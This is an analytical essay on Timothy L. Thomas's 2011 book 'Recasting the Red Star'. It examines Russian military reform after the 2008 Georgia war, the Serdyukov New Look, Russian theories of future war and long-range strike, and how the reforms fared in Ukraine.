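# Timothy L. Thomas's "Recasting the Red Star" (2011) on Russian military modernization

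## The book, its author and its readers

*Recasting the Red Star: Russia Forges Tradition and Technology through Toughness* is a study of the Russian armed forces by Timothy L. Thomas, an American analyst and retired army officer. The Foreign Military Studies Office (FMSO), a US Army research office at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, published it in 2011. Thomas wrote it after the five-day war of August 2008, in which Russia beat Georgia but performed badly enough to speed up a reorganization of its forces. Defense Minister Anatoliy Serdyukov ran the reorganization, which became known as the New Look. Thomas examines it and the military ideas around it using translated Russian newspapers, official documents and journals, including *Military Thought* (*Voennaya Mysl'*), the country's main journal of military theory. The title refers to the red star that Soviet soldiers wore from 1918 and that still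 appears in the corners of the Russian forces' banner.

Thomas came to the subject as a soldier. *Mr. Timothy L. Thomas* (2017), a witness biography prepared for the US Congress, outlines his career. He graduated from West Point, commanded a company in the 82nd Airborne Division and served there as a brigade intelligence officer. He then specialized in Soviet and Russian studies as a foreign area officer, directed Soviet studies at the US Army Russian Institute in Garmisch, Germany, and inspected Soviet tactical operations under a European security agreement. He also belonged to two Russian academies, which gave him some inside knowledge of the world he wrote about. According to bepress' *About Timothy Thomas*, he retired from the Army as a lieutenant colonel in 1993, spent 27 years at FMSO, moved to the research corporation MITRE, and wrote nine books on Russian and Chinese military affairs.

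FMSO belongs to the Army's Training and Doctrine Command. Its analysts use unclassified sources to study the doctrines and practices of foreign armed forces, and write for the armed services, the Department of Defense and civilian departments such as Treasury and Justice. The views in the book are Thomas's own and have no official standing. Thomas records in his acknowledgements that the 318th Information Operations Group in San Antonio, Texas, paid for the first printing and the intelligence staff of Training and Doctrine Command paid for the second. There is no sign that the money shaped the argument, but it suggests that information operations and intelligence staff wanted to read the book. Four of its thirteen chapters deal mainly with deception or information war.

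### Three threads and thirteen chapters

Thomas connects his material through the words tradition, technology and toughness. Tradition covers what survived from the tsarist and Soviet armies, including habits of thought and a long interest in deception. Technology covers informatization, which means fitting digital sensors, communications and computing into weapons and command, and it also includes a good deal about nanotechnology. Toughness has two meanings. In the foreword, FMSO's director, Tom Wilhelm, uses it to mean political will, the effort by the defense ministry and the country's leaders to break up clans, fight corruption and force reform on the officer corps. Thomas also uses it this way, for the backing that President Dmitriy Medvedev and Prime Minister Vladimir Putin gave Serdyukov. But when he lays out the plan of the book, he also places the Georgia war under toughness, as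 something forged in battle. His conclusions rely mainly on the political meaning.

The first four chapters are grouped under tradition, although chapter 1 is really about the New Look. In chapter 2 Thomas compares tsarist, Soviet and post-Soviet military traditions, from the soldier's oath (cut from 129 words to 41 in 1998) to the proper order of vodka toasts, and notes that the brutal hazing of conscripts goes against many of the older ones. Chapter 3 summarizes two Soviet-era books, one on the culture of military thought and one on its history from 1917 to June 1941. In chapter 4 he uses the National Security Strategy of May 2009 and the Military Doctrine of February 2010 to reconstruct how Moscow saw its surroundings, with special attention to the Arctic.

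Chapters 5 to 8 cover deception, informatization, the systems that link reconnaissance to precision weapons, and forecasts of future war. Chapters 9 to 12 return to Georgia and discuss Russian press coverage of the conflict, the question of which side lured the other into fighting, the lessons Russian writers drew for information war, and three books about the war. Chapter 13 gives the conclusions and updates earlier chapters that had already cleared review for publication. Three of the five appendices collect Russian definitions of information war, military culture and deception, one lists cyber attacks during the Georgian conflict, and one contains two maps of South Ossetia.

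### What the sources can support

Thomas used only open sources. Until August 2009 he relied on the Open Source Center, the US government translation service that succeeded the Foreign Broadcast Information Service. After that, contract translators did most of the translation, and Robert Love of FMSO translated some pieces himself and monitored the commercial translations. Thomas takes sole responsibility for choosing and interpreting the texts.

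In the chapter on future war, Thomas presents six perspectives. He says that Russia has produced literally hundreds and that his are among the most important, but he does not explain how he ranked them. He admits that the tsarist part of chapter 2 rests on a single Russian book, and his account of the red star's origin rests partly on Wikipedia. Where a Russian title is missing, he says, either the original had been lost or only an English translation was available, so readers have little chance of checking those passages against the Russian.

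Material like this is good evidence of what officers argue in print. In the first appendix, for instance, Thomas sets out definitions of information war from the Russian military, the foreign intelligence service and the Foreign Ministry in the 1990s, and finds that no two of them openly agreed. Published sources are enough to establish that, and to show that retired generals attacked the New Look by name in 2009.

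The book is much weaker on budgets. Chapter 1 gives the ten-year armaments program as $709 billion. In chapter 13, Medvedev is willing to spend 20 trillion rubles on a high-technology army, which Thomas converts to "approximately 681 million dollars", though he must mean billion. Both figures are politicians' promises, and readers cannot tell from newspapers how much of the money reached factories. The book has the same problem with equipment. Thomas reports in chapter 1 that the GLONASS navigation satellites would be at full strength in December 2010, but in chapter 13 he records that the December launch failed.

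Secret plans are even harder to learn about, and Thomas is not consistently careful when he writes about them. Chapter 7 includes a 2009 article in which three Russian officers describe automated long-range strikes combined with attacks on an enemy's information systems. In the body of the chapter, Thomas writes that the Russian military "may be considering" such operations, but in the introduction he writes that the concept "indicates planning for a strategic strike". An article by three officers supports the cautious wording, but it cannot establish that the General Staff, which plans for and directs Russia's forces, had adopted the idea.

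### Do Russian officers reason differently?

The book's boldest claim, made in chapter 8, is that the dialectic guides Russian thinking, whereas deductive and empirical logic guides American thinking. The Marxist dialectic that Soviet officers studied treats nature and society as always in motion, driven by internal contradictions. The struggle between opposites produces an uneven jump from one quality to another. Thomas gives the example of a tank, which an opponent may counter with an antitank weapon or some other unlike response. Extra armor may then counter the antitank weapon. On this view, Russian planning includes asymmetric responses from the start, attacking an opponent's weak points instead of matching its weapons, and a Western analyst who assumes a shared logic will misread what Russian officers write and do.

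Thomas cites Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet officer who spied for the West in the early 1960s. Penkovskiy wrote that if American, English and Soviet generals were given the same data, the American and the Englishman might reach similar answers, but the Soviet general would not. He gave four reasons: the Soviet general starts from Marxist premises about society and history, reasons by dialectics while the others use some form of deduction, obeys a different set of moral laws, and has radically different aims.

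Penkovskiy's explanation supports Thomas's argument less than Thomas suggests, because only one of its four reasons is about logic. People who reason in the same way will still disagree if they start from different premises or want different things, so the gap Penkovskiy described could exist even if the dialectic contributed nothing. The end of the Soviet Union also did away with official Marxist premises. In addition, Penkovskiy was explaining his own side to foreigners, which gave him a reason to emphasize differences.

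Thomas writes that the dialectic was at the core of a Soviet officer's education and remains alive in officers' minds today, a claim that spans the half-century between Penkovskiy and the New Look. It is plausible for men who trained before 1991, but in that passage he offers no syllabus, interviews or comparison of actual decisions to support it. His tank example doesn't support it either, because armies everywhere answer tanks with antitank weapons and antitank weapons with armor, and Thomas himself gives the American slang for adding armor, "up armor".

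The same chapter contains a simpler explanation. Shortly after Russia published a draft military doctrine in 1999, Defense Minister Igor Sergeyev said that the country would be unable to keep up with the leading Western powers on a "symmetrical" basis and should look for asymmetrical means instead. This is a weaker power's calculation, which an officer with no Marxist training could make.

It is true, more narrowly, that Russian military authors use the vocabulary of dialectics seriously. As late as 2008, Major General I. N. Vorobyov, a prominent theorist, wrote in *Military Thought* that the study of the future arises from dialectical principles. Russian terms can also differ slightly in meaning from their English equivalents. Thomas notes that Webster's dictionary defines asymmetry as "not symmetrical", while the standard Russian dictionary by S. I. Ozhegov has "the absence or destruction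 of symmetry", and he takes the Russian sense to be more active. A single dictionary entry is weak evidence of a cultural difference, but his advice to read Russian terms in their own context is sound and does not depend on any theory of the Russian mind.

### Verdict and reception

The book's overall judgment is favorable but hedged. Wilhelm writes in the foreword that Russia's forces are on their way back to becoming a legitimate military power, with a long road and many potential pitfalls ahead, and that Thomas thinks Russia may not yet be "back" but is making good progress. Thomas reaches nearly the same conclusion in chapter 13. He calls 2010 the year in which reform "really acquired teeth", but he also lists failed missile tests and the lost satellites, cites the journalist Alexander Goltz's warning about growing hatred of Serdyukov among officers, and leaves open whether the changes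 will do the force lasting good. He still concludes that "the recasting of the Red Star is well-underway". This judgment about direction is difficult to test because neither man defines what being "back" would require.

Searches of the *Journal of Slavic Military Studies*, *Military Review* and *Parameters* found no review of the book. Its influence is easier to see in other writers' citations of it.

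One of the book's readers was Thomas Braun, a German air force major on the staff of his country's representative to NATO's Military Committee. In *The Russian Military in 2020* (2012), Braun took much of his factual background on the New Look from *Recasting the Red Star*: the failed reforms of the 1990s, Serdyukov's appointment, the unified command system, the shortage of trained sergeants, and the cut in General Staff Academy admissions to sixteen officers. Even his material from Goltz's 2004 book on the army's "lost years" comes through Timothy Thomas.

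Braun then rejects the verdict. He thought events were taking a different course, because structures and guidelines were changing and the mentality of the Russian military was about to change drastically as well. He expected a new kind of force, one that NATO might cooperate with, and no "Re-Rising of the Red Star". The disagreement is partly over the metaphor, since Braun treats the red star as the old Soviet army, whereas Thomas meant by "recasting" that the old emblem was taking a new shape. They also disagree on substance, and Braun's assessment is more sober than the one in chapter 13. He thought combat readiness had declined since the reforms began and would not recover soon, and he reports that the new brigades had only 75 percent of their personnel in 2011.

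King's (2017) master's thesis at the University of Colorado, *Reflexive Control and Disinformation in Putin's Wars*, drew on a different part of the book, which covers reflexive control. This is the technique of feeding an opponent prepared information so that he freely chooses the decision you want. King took from the book a list of the theory's leading authors and two Cold War examples: the oversized fake missiles that Moscow paraded to mislead Western intelligence, and Soviet suspicion that President Reagan's missile defense program was a trick to make Moscow waste resources.

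King also quotes a 1996 conference report by Major General I. N. Turko, using Thomas as the source. The quoted words concern the danger of reflexive control by the enemy, but King turns them into advice that Russian commanders should make reflexive control their main focus. Thomas's translations gave students access to Russian texts they might never have found, but a reader who reads only the translation cannot catch such a mistake.

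Thomas himself was the book's most persistent user. In 2015 the Foreign Military Studies Office published another of his studies, on Russian military strategy, which Wilhelm's foreword presents as a supplement to *Recasting the Red Star*. It returns to future war, asymmetric methods and reflexive control, gives a whole chapter to "thinking like a Russian officer", and adds Putin's personality, the Arctic and the war in Ukraine. In 2011 Thomas had found it encouraging that Serdyukov foresaw NATO as a partner, but in the dedication of the 2015 book he describes a revitalized military that again considers the United States an adversary.

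*Russian Military Thought* (Thomas, 2019), a report that MITRE produced for US European Command, puts the claim about Russian minds in a more testable form. Thomas still holds that Russian military thought differs from Western thought, but his main complaint is now about "mirror-imaging", the habit of projecting Western concepts such as hybrid warfare or the grey zone onto Russian planners who may not use them. Anyone who reads the Russian journals can check whether a given concept appears there. MITRE's summary of the report does not contain the word "dialectic". Thomas describes Russian thinking there as a set of working practices, including forecasting the shape of future conflict, weighing the balance of forces, deceiving the opponent and studying other armies' wars.

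## The 2008 Georgia war and the Serdyukov reform

South Ossetia, a small region on Georgia's northern border with Russia, broke away from Georgia in a war in 1991 and 1992. Russian, Georgian and Ossetian peacekeepers then policed a ceasefire, which began to break down in the summer of 2008. On the night of 7 August Georgian artillery shelled the region's capital, Tskhinvali, and Georgian troops entered the town the next day. Russian forces came south through the Roki Tunnel under the Caucasus mountains, and by the night of 10 August most of the Georgians had left South Ossetia. The Russians kept advancing, took up positions in Gori, Senaki and the port of Poti, cut Georgia's main east-west road and stopped short of the capital, Tbilisi. Forces from Abkhazia, another breakaway region, seized the upper Kodori Valley with Russian support. French President Nicolas Sarkozy negotiated a ceasefire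 on 12 August.

About 850 people died in the war, according to the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Conflict in Georgia (2009), which the European Union set up under the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini. Georgia reported losing 170 servicemen and Russia 67. More than 100,000 civilians fled their homes.

### Complaints from the winning side

Russia won quickly, but chapter 9 of the Foreign Military Studies Office book contains many Russian complaints about the army's performance. Anatoliy Tsyganok, a retired colonel who ran a military forecasting center, praised the army for doubling its numbers in South Ossetia within 24 hours, using a single tunnel and a narrow 167-kilometer road. He then listed its faults. The GLONASS navigation system had only 13 of the 24 satellites it needed in orbit, and the troops lacked receivers. Russian forces did not use electronic warfare to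 suppress Georgian air defenses. There were no controllers on the ground to direct aircraft, so armored columns advanced without air cover. Gun flashes blinded the night sights, and Russian units sometimes fired on one another. The army had almost no drones, because the Pchela models it had flown in Chechnya were practically worn out. Tsyganok also blamed a 1998 decision that moved helicopters from the ground forces to an air force with no experts in supporting troops.

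Viktor Baranets, a former officer turned journalist, wrote that radios worked so poorly that troops called their headquarters on their own mobile phones. One general reportedly used a newspaper correspondent's satellite phone. Baranets attributed the loss of four aircraft to a passive response to Georgia's air defenses. Alexander Goltz, the journalist who had written of the army's "lost years", questioned whether the war counted as a victory, arguing that it had left Russia isolated, without support even from China, Venezuela or Belarus.

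The complaints about equipment and coordination are credible because people with different interests repeatedly made them. Lieutenant General Vladimir Shamanov, then in charge of combat training, cited poor coordination between ground troops and the air force, unreliable communications and weak reconnaissance. Tsyganok and Makhmut Gareev, an elderly general and theorist, both wanted helicopters back under army commanders.

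Officials were more positive, and President Medvedev predicted that the operation would be remembered as one of the most glorious chapters in the history of the armed forces. Nikolay Makarov, chief of the General Staff, thought that more money for precision weapons, satellites, air defense and aviation would fix the shortcomings. But Sergey Mayev, a retired general who had run the army's armor directorate, counted more than 3,000 financial violations in government defense orders in the first half of 2008 and said that some arms makers had more money than they could spend. If he was right, extra money alone would not have produced better radios. By December Makarov was also conceding "serious deficiencies".

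### Who drew whom into war?

Thomas devotes chapter 10 to who was to blame for the war, focusing largely on which side tricked the other into a "bear trap." Georgian officials said that Russia hinted it would stay out while using South Ossetian forces to attack Georgian villages until Georgia had to respond. Vitaliy Shlykov, who chaired a public commission advising the Russian defense ministry, argued that Georgia set the trap because its president, Mikhail Saakashvili, wanted to provoke an invasion that would make Russia look like the aggressor.

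Some of the evidence implicates Moscow in starting the war. Russian officials drew up a detailed timeline of Georgian movements but published none for their own troops. Georgia released a telephone intercept from about 3:45 a.m. on 7 August in which South Ossetian border guards seemed to be discussing Russian units passing through the tunnel. A wounded Russian captain, Denis Sidristy, recalled receiving the order to advance on Tskhinvali that day, and the article quoting him later disappeared from the web.

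Other evidence suggests that Georgia started the war. On the night of the attack, the Georgian peacekeeping commander, General Mamuka Kurashvili, said that Georgia was restoring "constitutional order", a phrase that does not describe repelling an invasion. The government later disowned the remark. Erosi Kitsmarishvili, Georgia's former ambassador to Moscow, testified that a minister had boasted in June that Georgia could take Tskhinvali in three hours. He also said that information from Moscow had convinced Saakashvili's circle that Russia would not defend the region.

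Thomas says he cannot settle who started the war. He thinks more of the evidence points to Georgia, but adds that Russia may have lured it into doing so by reflexive control. The first judgment is sound, but the second is much harder to test because almost any evidence fits it. The intercept, for example, fits if it is genuine and shows that Russian troops moved early, but it also fits if the Russians planted a fake as bait, a possibility Thomas himself raises. Kitsmarishvili is the best witness for a Russian lure, but he did not say who had passed on the information, and he soon reversed another part of his testimony, that Washington had given Georgia a "green light". The three books reviewed in Chapter 12, *The Guns of August 2008*, Ronald Asmus's *A Little War That Shook the World* and the Russian study *The Tanks of August*, give different timelines.

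The fact-finding mission drew on experts, questionnaires answered by all sides and visits to the battlefield, and it reached firmer conclusions. It found that open hostilities began with the Georgian attack and that the attack had no justification in international law. It judged that shelling a town with rocket launchers for much of the night was neither necessary nor proportionate, even if Georgia was defending its villages. The mission could not substantiate Georgia's claim of a large Russian incursion before 8 August.

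The mission also faulted Russia. It thought that some Russian troops other than the peacekeepers were in South Ossetia before 2:30 p.m. on 8 August, the official time of entry, and that Russian aircraft had begun their attacks that morning. (According to Shlykov, the aircraft were still inactive at noon.) In the mission's view, Russia could lawfully defend its peacekeepers if they were attacked, but much of what it did afterward went "far beyond the reasonable limits of defence". The mission rejected the Russian charge of genocide against Ossetians and found signs of ethnic cleansing against Georgians.

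The mission's explanation of the war is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a master plan. It describes "a series of mistakes, misperceptions and missed opportunities on all sides" and declines to assign overall responsibility to one party. The mission had no access to intelligence reports or intelligence satellite imagery, so it could not rule out a secret Russian provocation. Still, its report is the better guide to who fired first and who then went too far. Six years later, de Waal (2015), in *The Still-Topical Tagliavini Report*, still considered it a useful baseline when many people were rewriting the history of the war.

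### The New Look in figures

The war sped up a reform that *The Russian Military Today and Tomorrow* (Blank and Weitz, 2010) traces back to at least 2005 or 2006. Putin appointed Serdyukov, then head of the tax service, as defense minister in February 2007 and ordered him to fight corruption and waste. Makarov's predecessor, Yuriy Baluyevskiy, opposed Serdyukov's plans and lost his post shortly before the fighting in Georgia.

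The reform's main aim was to end reliance on an army that needed a long mobilization before it could fight. In December 2009 Serdyukov reported that 85 army brigades could deploy within an hour of an alert. Before the reform, orders passed through four levels: military district, army, division and regiment. Thomas describes three in the new system: district, operational command and brigade. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Military Reform and Defense Policy*, written for the US Congress in 2011, leaves out the middle level and lists only strategic commands and brigades.

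In July 2010 Medvedev signed a decree merging six military districts into four, with headquarters in St. Petersburg, Yekaterinburg, Rostov-on-Don and Khabarovsk. Each district also served as a joint strategic command whose commander controlled the army, navy, air force and air defense units in his area. Nuclear forces stayed under central control. The change addressed Shlykov's 2008 complaint that the lack of unified commands was a major weakness.

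Serdyukov's most painful measure, announced on 14 October 2008, was a planned cut in the number of officers from 355,000 to 150,000 within three years, a reduction of 58 percent. He described the existing corps as an egg, fat in the middle, and wanted a pyramid. Thomas gives figures for each rank, which can be used to check both shapes.

| Rank | Before | Share of officers | Planned | Share of officers |
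|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel | 25,665 | 7% | 9,114 | 6% |
| Lieutenant colonel | 88,678 | 25% | 15,000 | 10% |
| Major | 99,550 | 28% | 25,000 | 17% |
| Captain | 90,000 | 25% | 40,000 | 27% |
| Senior lieutenant | 50,000 | 14% | 60,000 | 40% |

The table omits 1,107 officers before the reform and 886 after, presumably generals and admirals. Majors were the largest group in the old corps, outnumbering senior lieutenants two to one. In the planned corps, each rank is larger than the one above it, and senior lieutenants outnumber majors 2.4 to one. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels together drop from 60 percent of all officers to 33 percent.

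Very little of this change comes from recruiting young officers. If the number of senior lieutenants had stayed at 50,000, the other cuts alone would have raised their share from 14 to 36 percent. The pyramid depended on removing three in four majors and five in six lieutenant colonels, which helps explain the anger in the officer corps. The cuts also removed the spare officers that an army needs to lead reservists when it calls them up. The ministry later raised its target. The Congressional Research Service gives the adjusted figure as 220,000 officers, 70,000 more than the figure in chapter 1.

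The other half of the reform was new equipment. Nearly a fifth of the $709 billion armaments program was for research and development, and part was for other security agencies. Serdyukov promised that modern weapons would make up 70 percent of the total by 2020. A year later Medvedev promised 30 percent by 2015 and 70 percent "in the future". Serdyukov also admitted that he could not afford to man the force with paid volunteers, so the number of conscripts was rising. Thomas reasonably concludes that high-technology weapons had priority.

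### The opponents and the exercise

Several retired generals attacked the plan in early 2009. Leonid Ivashov thought it was not really building a military organization. Alexander Vladimirov said it matched no strategy and so had no chance of success. Mikhail Babich, a deputy chairman of the parliamentary defense committee, claimed none of the 85 brigades was ready for combat. Alexander Khramchikhin, an analyst in Moscow, joked that in a war with Russia, the Chinese army's biggest problem would be finding the Russian one. He thought the new force was too small.

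Thomas answers that the generals' criticism predated the new National Security Strategy and Military Doctrine, which gave the reform a basis. He adds that most senior serving officers appeared to agree with the high command. Neither reply is very strong. The analyst Keir Giles, whom the Congressional Research Service cites, found that the doctrine largely failed to reflect the reform and still discussed mobilizing reserves, which the new brigades were supposed to make much less necessary. Vladimirov could fairly have said that the army Russia was building did not match its written strategy. Thomas himself notes that the commander of the ground forces and two other senior men lost their posts in January 2010, reportedly because they disagreed with the New Look, which gave other serving officers good reason to keep quiet.

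Documents could not settle Babich's and Khramchikhin's claims about what the brigades could do, so Thomas looks at Vostok-2010, a ten-day exercise that began on 29 June 2010 in Russia's Far East. Brigades traveled across the country without their heavy equipment and collected it on arrival. Aircraft fought off a simulated air attack, the navy practiced hunting submarines and landing troops, and the ground forces marched, crossed rivers and finished by simulating the explosion of a nuclear mine. Serdyukov said the main goal was "to test and validate" the new organization. The armed forces acknowledged a shortage of trained sergeants and problems with supply and new combat systems.

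An exercise like this can show that soldiers reach the right station and find working vehicles there, which is useful to know about a force designed to move quickly. It does not test how a brigade copes when an enemy jams its radios or kills a third of its infantry. The ministry that designed the reform also judged the results, and Thomas gives no arrival times or breakdown rates that would let an outsider check them. Gareev had made a similar point in 2008 about NATO exercises, in which, he said, commanders wrote the enemy's moves as well as their own. He quoted Marshal Zhukov, who used the word "pampering" for training in which everyone knows everything beforehand.

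Thomas suggests that the nuclear mine may have been a signal to neighbors that Russia could defend itself without intercontinental missiles. Khramchikhin concluded after the exercise that the new forces could not repel a serious threat without nuclear weapons. Both can be true, and this dependence on nuclear weapons would be a considerable limitation for an army that was supposed to be recovering its conventional strength.

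### After Serdyukov

Serdyukov had been appointed to fight corruption, but Putin dismissed him in November 2012 during a corruption investigation into sales of defense ministry property. Sergei Shoigu took over the ministry, and Valery Gerasimov replaced Makarov at the General Staff.

They kept the joint commands and the emphasis on readiness but undid part of the structure. In 2013 Shoigu restored two famous divisions near Moscow, the Tamanskaya and the Kantemirovskaya, and others followed. The process continues. In July 2026 Gerasimov told Putin that a brigade that had fought at Kostiantynivka, in eastern Ukraine, would become a division, according to Life.ru's *Герасимов* (2026). The four-district structure didn't last either. The Northern Fleet gained district status in 2021 and lost it in 2024, when Putin split the Western district into Moscow and Leningrad districts.

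Official figures showed more progress toward the equipment target. Shoigu announced in December 2020 that the share of modern weapons had passed 70 percent. But this was the ministry's own count, and it included modernized Soviet designs as well as new ones. The figure is weak evidence that troops had enough drones, secure radios or trained crews.

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a far harder test than the war in Georgia. Whisler and Kofman (2026), in *A Return to Mass*, describe an army built for the wrong kind of war. Russia sent in more than 150 battalion tactical groups, each a battalion reinforced with artillery and other support from its parent brigade or regiment. The groups relied on contract soldiers and suited a short local conflict, but they had too little infantry, and Russia had no system for replacing losses.

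Brigades and regiments had 70 to 90 percent of their personnel, and about a third of those were conscripts, whom the Kremlin was unwilling to send to war. That left 47 to 60 percent of a full unit, enough for about two of its four combat battalions, which matches what Whisler and Kofman report. Some units could send only one. Serdyukov's inability to pay for a volunteer army, which chapter 1 mentions only in passing, turned out to matter more than most of the reform's headline figures.

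Serdyukov does not deserve all the blame. Whisler and Kofman describe three decades in which Russia favored small, ready ground forces and neglected its reserves. By 2022 regiments had returned alongside the brigades and suffered from the same shortage of men, so the choice between brigades and divisions cannot have been the main problem. Serdyukov had also said openly in December 2008 that the army was meant to fight at least three regional or local conflicts. That purpose covered another war like the one in Georgia, but not the occupation of Ukraine, which Putin decided to attempt.

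Other recent work puts more weight on command. Terauchi (2026), in *ウクライナ侵攻におけるロシア軍諸兵科連合戦闘の適応と限界*, a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, finds that the battalion groups struggled to keep infantry, armor, artillery and engineers working together in early 2022. Having all these elements was not enough without the communications and commanders to coordinate them. Tsyganok and Shamanov had made a similar point about Georgia fourteen years earlier. RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation*, published by the British defense institute in July 2026, finds Russian forces flexible in their tactics but still rigid at the level where commanders plan whole operations. Makarov had expected the new command system to speed up decisions.

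Later events supported Khramchikhin's joke about an army too small to find. Whisler and Kofman note that Russia began the war in Ukraine with one of the smallest armies it had fielded in more than a century. It has since expanded the force in and around Ukraine to over 700,000 and will probably keep much of that size, along with a greater reliance on mobilization. This only partly supports the generals who defended the old mass army, because Ukrainian drones, mines, artillery and prepared defenses have made it dangerous to concentrate large numbers of troops, and the bigger army has not achieved a major breakthrough.

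## Long-range strike and forecasts of future war

In chapter 7, Thomas traces what Russian officers have written since the 1980s about finding a target and destroying it almost at once. The central idea is the reconnaissance-strike complex, in which sensors, a command post and precision weapons form one automated system that works in near real time. Despite this long-standing interest, Russian troops in Georgia had few working drones and no controllers on the ground to direct aircraft.

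### From sensor to missile

Colonel V. G. Reznichenko described four parts of the complex in a 1987 Soviet book on tactics. An automated system finds targets and guides weapons to them. A mobile control center on the ground turns the reconnaissance data into commands. The weapons are homing missiles and guided cluster bombs. The fourth part determines the exact positions of the other three, since an error in a launcher's position can shift the point of impact.

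Soviet authors wrote about the complex as if it were foreign. The official military dictionary of 1986 labeled it a foreign term and illustrated it with two American projects, one for attacking air-defense radars and another, Assault Breaker, for attacking tank groups up to 120 miles behind the front. Thomas notes that Soviet writers commonly credited foreign sources to avoid revealing the characteristics of their own systems. The texts are therefore poor evidence of what the Soviet army had, since the American projects were real and a reader cannot tell where the description of them ends and that of Soviet systems begins.

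After the US-led victory over Iraq in 1991, Russian authors became more interested in missiles that could make decisions in flight. In 1995 Major General V. A. Denisenko and two other officers described one in *Military Thought*. It would correct its course after identifying the target, dodge interceptors and, if it couldn't find the target, choose the most important alternative nearby. The officers were describing a weapon they wanted, since their article left problems unsolved, including how to identify targets reliably and how to get the missile's artificial intelligence to choose well against moving targets. Thomas lists these problems but then writes that the guidance system "enabled" the evasive maneuver, as if the missile existed.

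In a 2009 article in the journal *Air and Space Defense*, Igor Morozov, Sergey Baushev and Oleg Kaminskiy arranged the Russian concepts in order of increasing range.

| Concept | Range | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance-fire complex | Up to 30–40 km | Artillery joined to reconnaissance and automated fire control |
| Reconnaissance-strike complex | Up to 200 km | Automated weapons that detect and destroy important ground targets |
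| Reconnaissance-strike system | Up to 500 km, sometimes more | A set of automated strike and support complexes |
| Information-strike system | Over 500 km | Precision weapons used against one or many distant targets under a single plan |

Satellites make the longer ranges possible, because they can locate targets while Russian units stay out of the enemy's reach. But even at the shortest range, the equipment was unreliable. The three officers' example of a reconnaissance-fire complex paired the Smerch rocket launcher with the Pchela-1, the worn-out drone Tsyganok complained about. At longer ranges, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, in force until 2019, barred Russia from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Strikes at those distances would have had to come from aircraft, ships or submarines.

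Thomas also quotes a formula for getting from detection to kill. An endnote traces it to a conversation in Moscow in January 1999 with Vladimir Slipchenko, a retired general who wrote widely on future war:

Destruction capability = exposure of the target × precision and speed of the strike

The formula has no units, and Thomas gives no method for measuring its terms. It can be made usable by treating each term as a fraction between 0 and 1. In an invented example, reconnaissance has a 0.8 chance of finding a mobile launcher, the missile has a 0.7 chance of hitting a launcher that stays put, and there is a 0.5 chance that the missile arrives before the launcher drives away. The product is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28. Improving the missile's accuracy to 0.9 raises the product only to 0.36, while using faster communications to improve the chance of arriving in time to 0.9 raises it to 0.50. Because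 the terms multiply, an army gains most by improving the weakest one, which for Russia was often speed. In 2005 Colonel S. I. Matveyev hoped for systems that would attack three to seven minutes after detection, with a 50 percent chance of destroying the target.

### The information-strike operation

The three officers writing in 2009 also defined an information-strike operation as a coordinated series of information strikes, engagements and battles intended to disrupt an enemy's control of troops and weapons and destroy the information the enemy relies on. They expected a future war to open with a preemptive information war for political, legal and psychological advantage, followed by attacks on enemy satellites and then by air, naval and land offensives.

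Thomas first writes that Russian planners "may be considering" such strikes. In the conclusions of chapter 7 he writes that they "are considering" them, although he adds no evidence about the operation in between.

The information-strike operation was not a new concept in 2009, although chapter 7 says it was. In chapter 13 Thomas summarizes a 2007 article titled "The Information-Strike Operation" by Vorobyov, the theorist who linked forecasting to dialectics. Vorobyov's definition is so close to the later one that the three officers probably borrowed it or used the same source. His version was less grand than theirs, since it could be tactical as well as strategic, and in a local war it would consist largely of jamming, false information, malicious software and attacks on command posts. Thomas also suggests in chapter 13 that the operation might be a Russian counter to the X-37B, an American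 unmanned spaceplane, but the X-37B first reached orbit in 2010, three years after Vorobyov's article.

The best support for Thomas comes from a speech in early 2010, in which Makarov said that information warfare would begin before open hostilities, continue throughout them and target key infrastructure. Because Makarov was chief of the General Staff, this carries more weight than a journal article. But he was describing modern war in general, and Thomas's summary of the speech does not mention the information-strike operation by name. Even with the speech, the book supports the claim that the Russians "are considering" the operation, but not that they are "planning" its introduction.

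### What the theorists expected

Slipchenko called the coming form of conflict non-contact war, or sixth-generation warfare. He expected armies to fight from a distance with precision weapons and attacks on information systems. The main targets would be the structures and systems that support people's lives, and people would suffer indirectly.

Gareev emphasized the initial period of war. He thought strikes deep inside a country could now decide a war at its start, so Russia had to be ready beforehand. He was more cautious than Slipchenko about what technology could do alone, and warned against neglecting land forces. In March 2010 he pointed out that the American and NATO campaigns in Iraq, Yugoslavia and Afghanistan had been one-sided, and that nobody knew what would happen when two high-technology forces met. This is the most useful remark in the chapter, because most of the other forecasts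 extrapolate from those same campaigns.

Lieutenant General S. A. Bogdanov and Colonel V. N. Gorbunov identified six trends in *Military Thought*. They expected:

- more weapons using artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, robotics and new physical principles, some with effects comparable to those of nuclear weapons
- a larger role for forces in air and space
- information superiority as a main condition of success
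- shorter preparation and faster operations
- automated global networks in place of rigid vertical command
- more use of special forces.

Makarov's speech followed much of this list. He too compared artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, robots and new physical principles with nuclear weapons, and thought that the whole planet could become a theater of operations. He or his staff had very likely read the article, so his agreement doesn't independently support its forecasts. But it does show that ideas from the journal could reach the top of the General Staff, which is a good reason to read the journal. Makarov added that fast intelligence and automated control would make full mobilization unnecessary.

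Artificial intelligence is a minor subject in the book. In 1995 the term meant guidance software for a missile, and later authors used it for automated command systems. The comparison with nuclear weapons covers four technologies, and Thomas reports no explanation of how any one of them would have such an effect. Some officers were more restrained. In a 2008 proposal for linking reconnaissance to precision weapons, the four authors kept people responsible for recognizing targets and deciding whether to strike.

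Russian forecasters also draw on one another's work. Bogdanov appears to have returned to the subject a few years later with a new co-author. In *The Nature and Content of a New-Generation War*, Chekinov and Bogdanov (2013) drew partly on other Russian experts' publications. A prediction that appears in several Russian articles may therefore have come from a single author.

### Asymmetry and disorganization

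Some of the asymmetric responses that Thomas collects in chapter 8 are simple and practical. During NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo, smoke threw precision missiles off target and Serbian crews switched on their radars only briefly. In 2008 Gareev proposed attacking the communications, navigation and command systems that link an enemy's forces, reasoning that Russia did not need to destroy every weapon.

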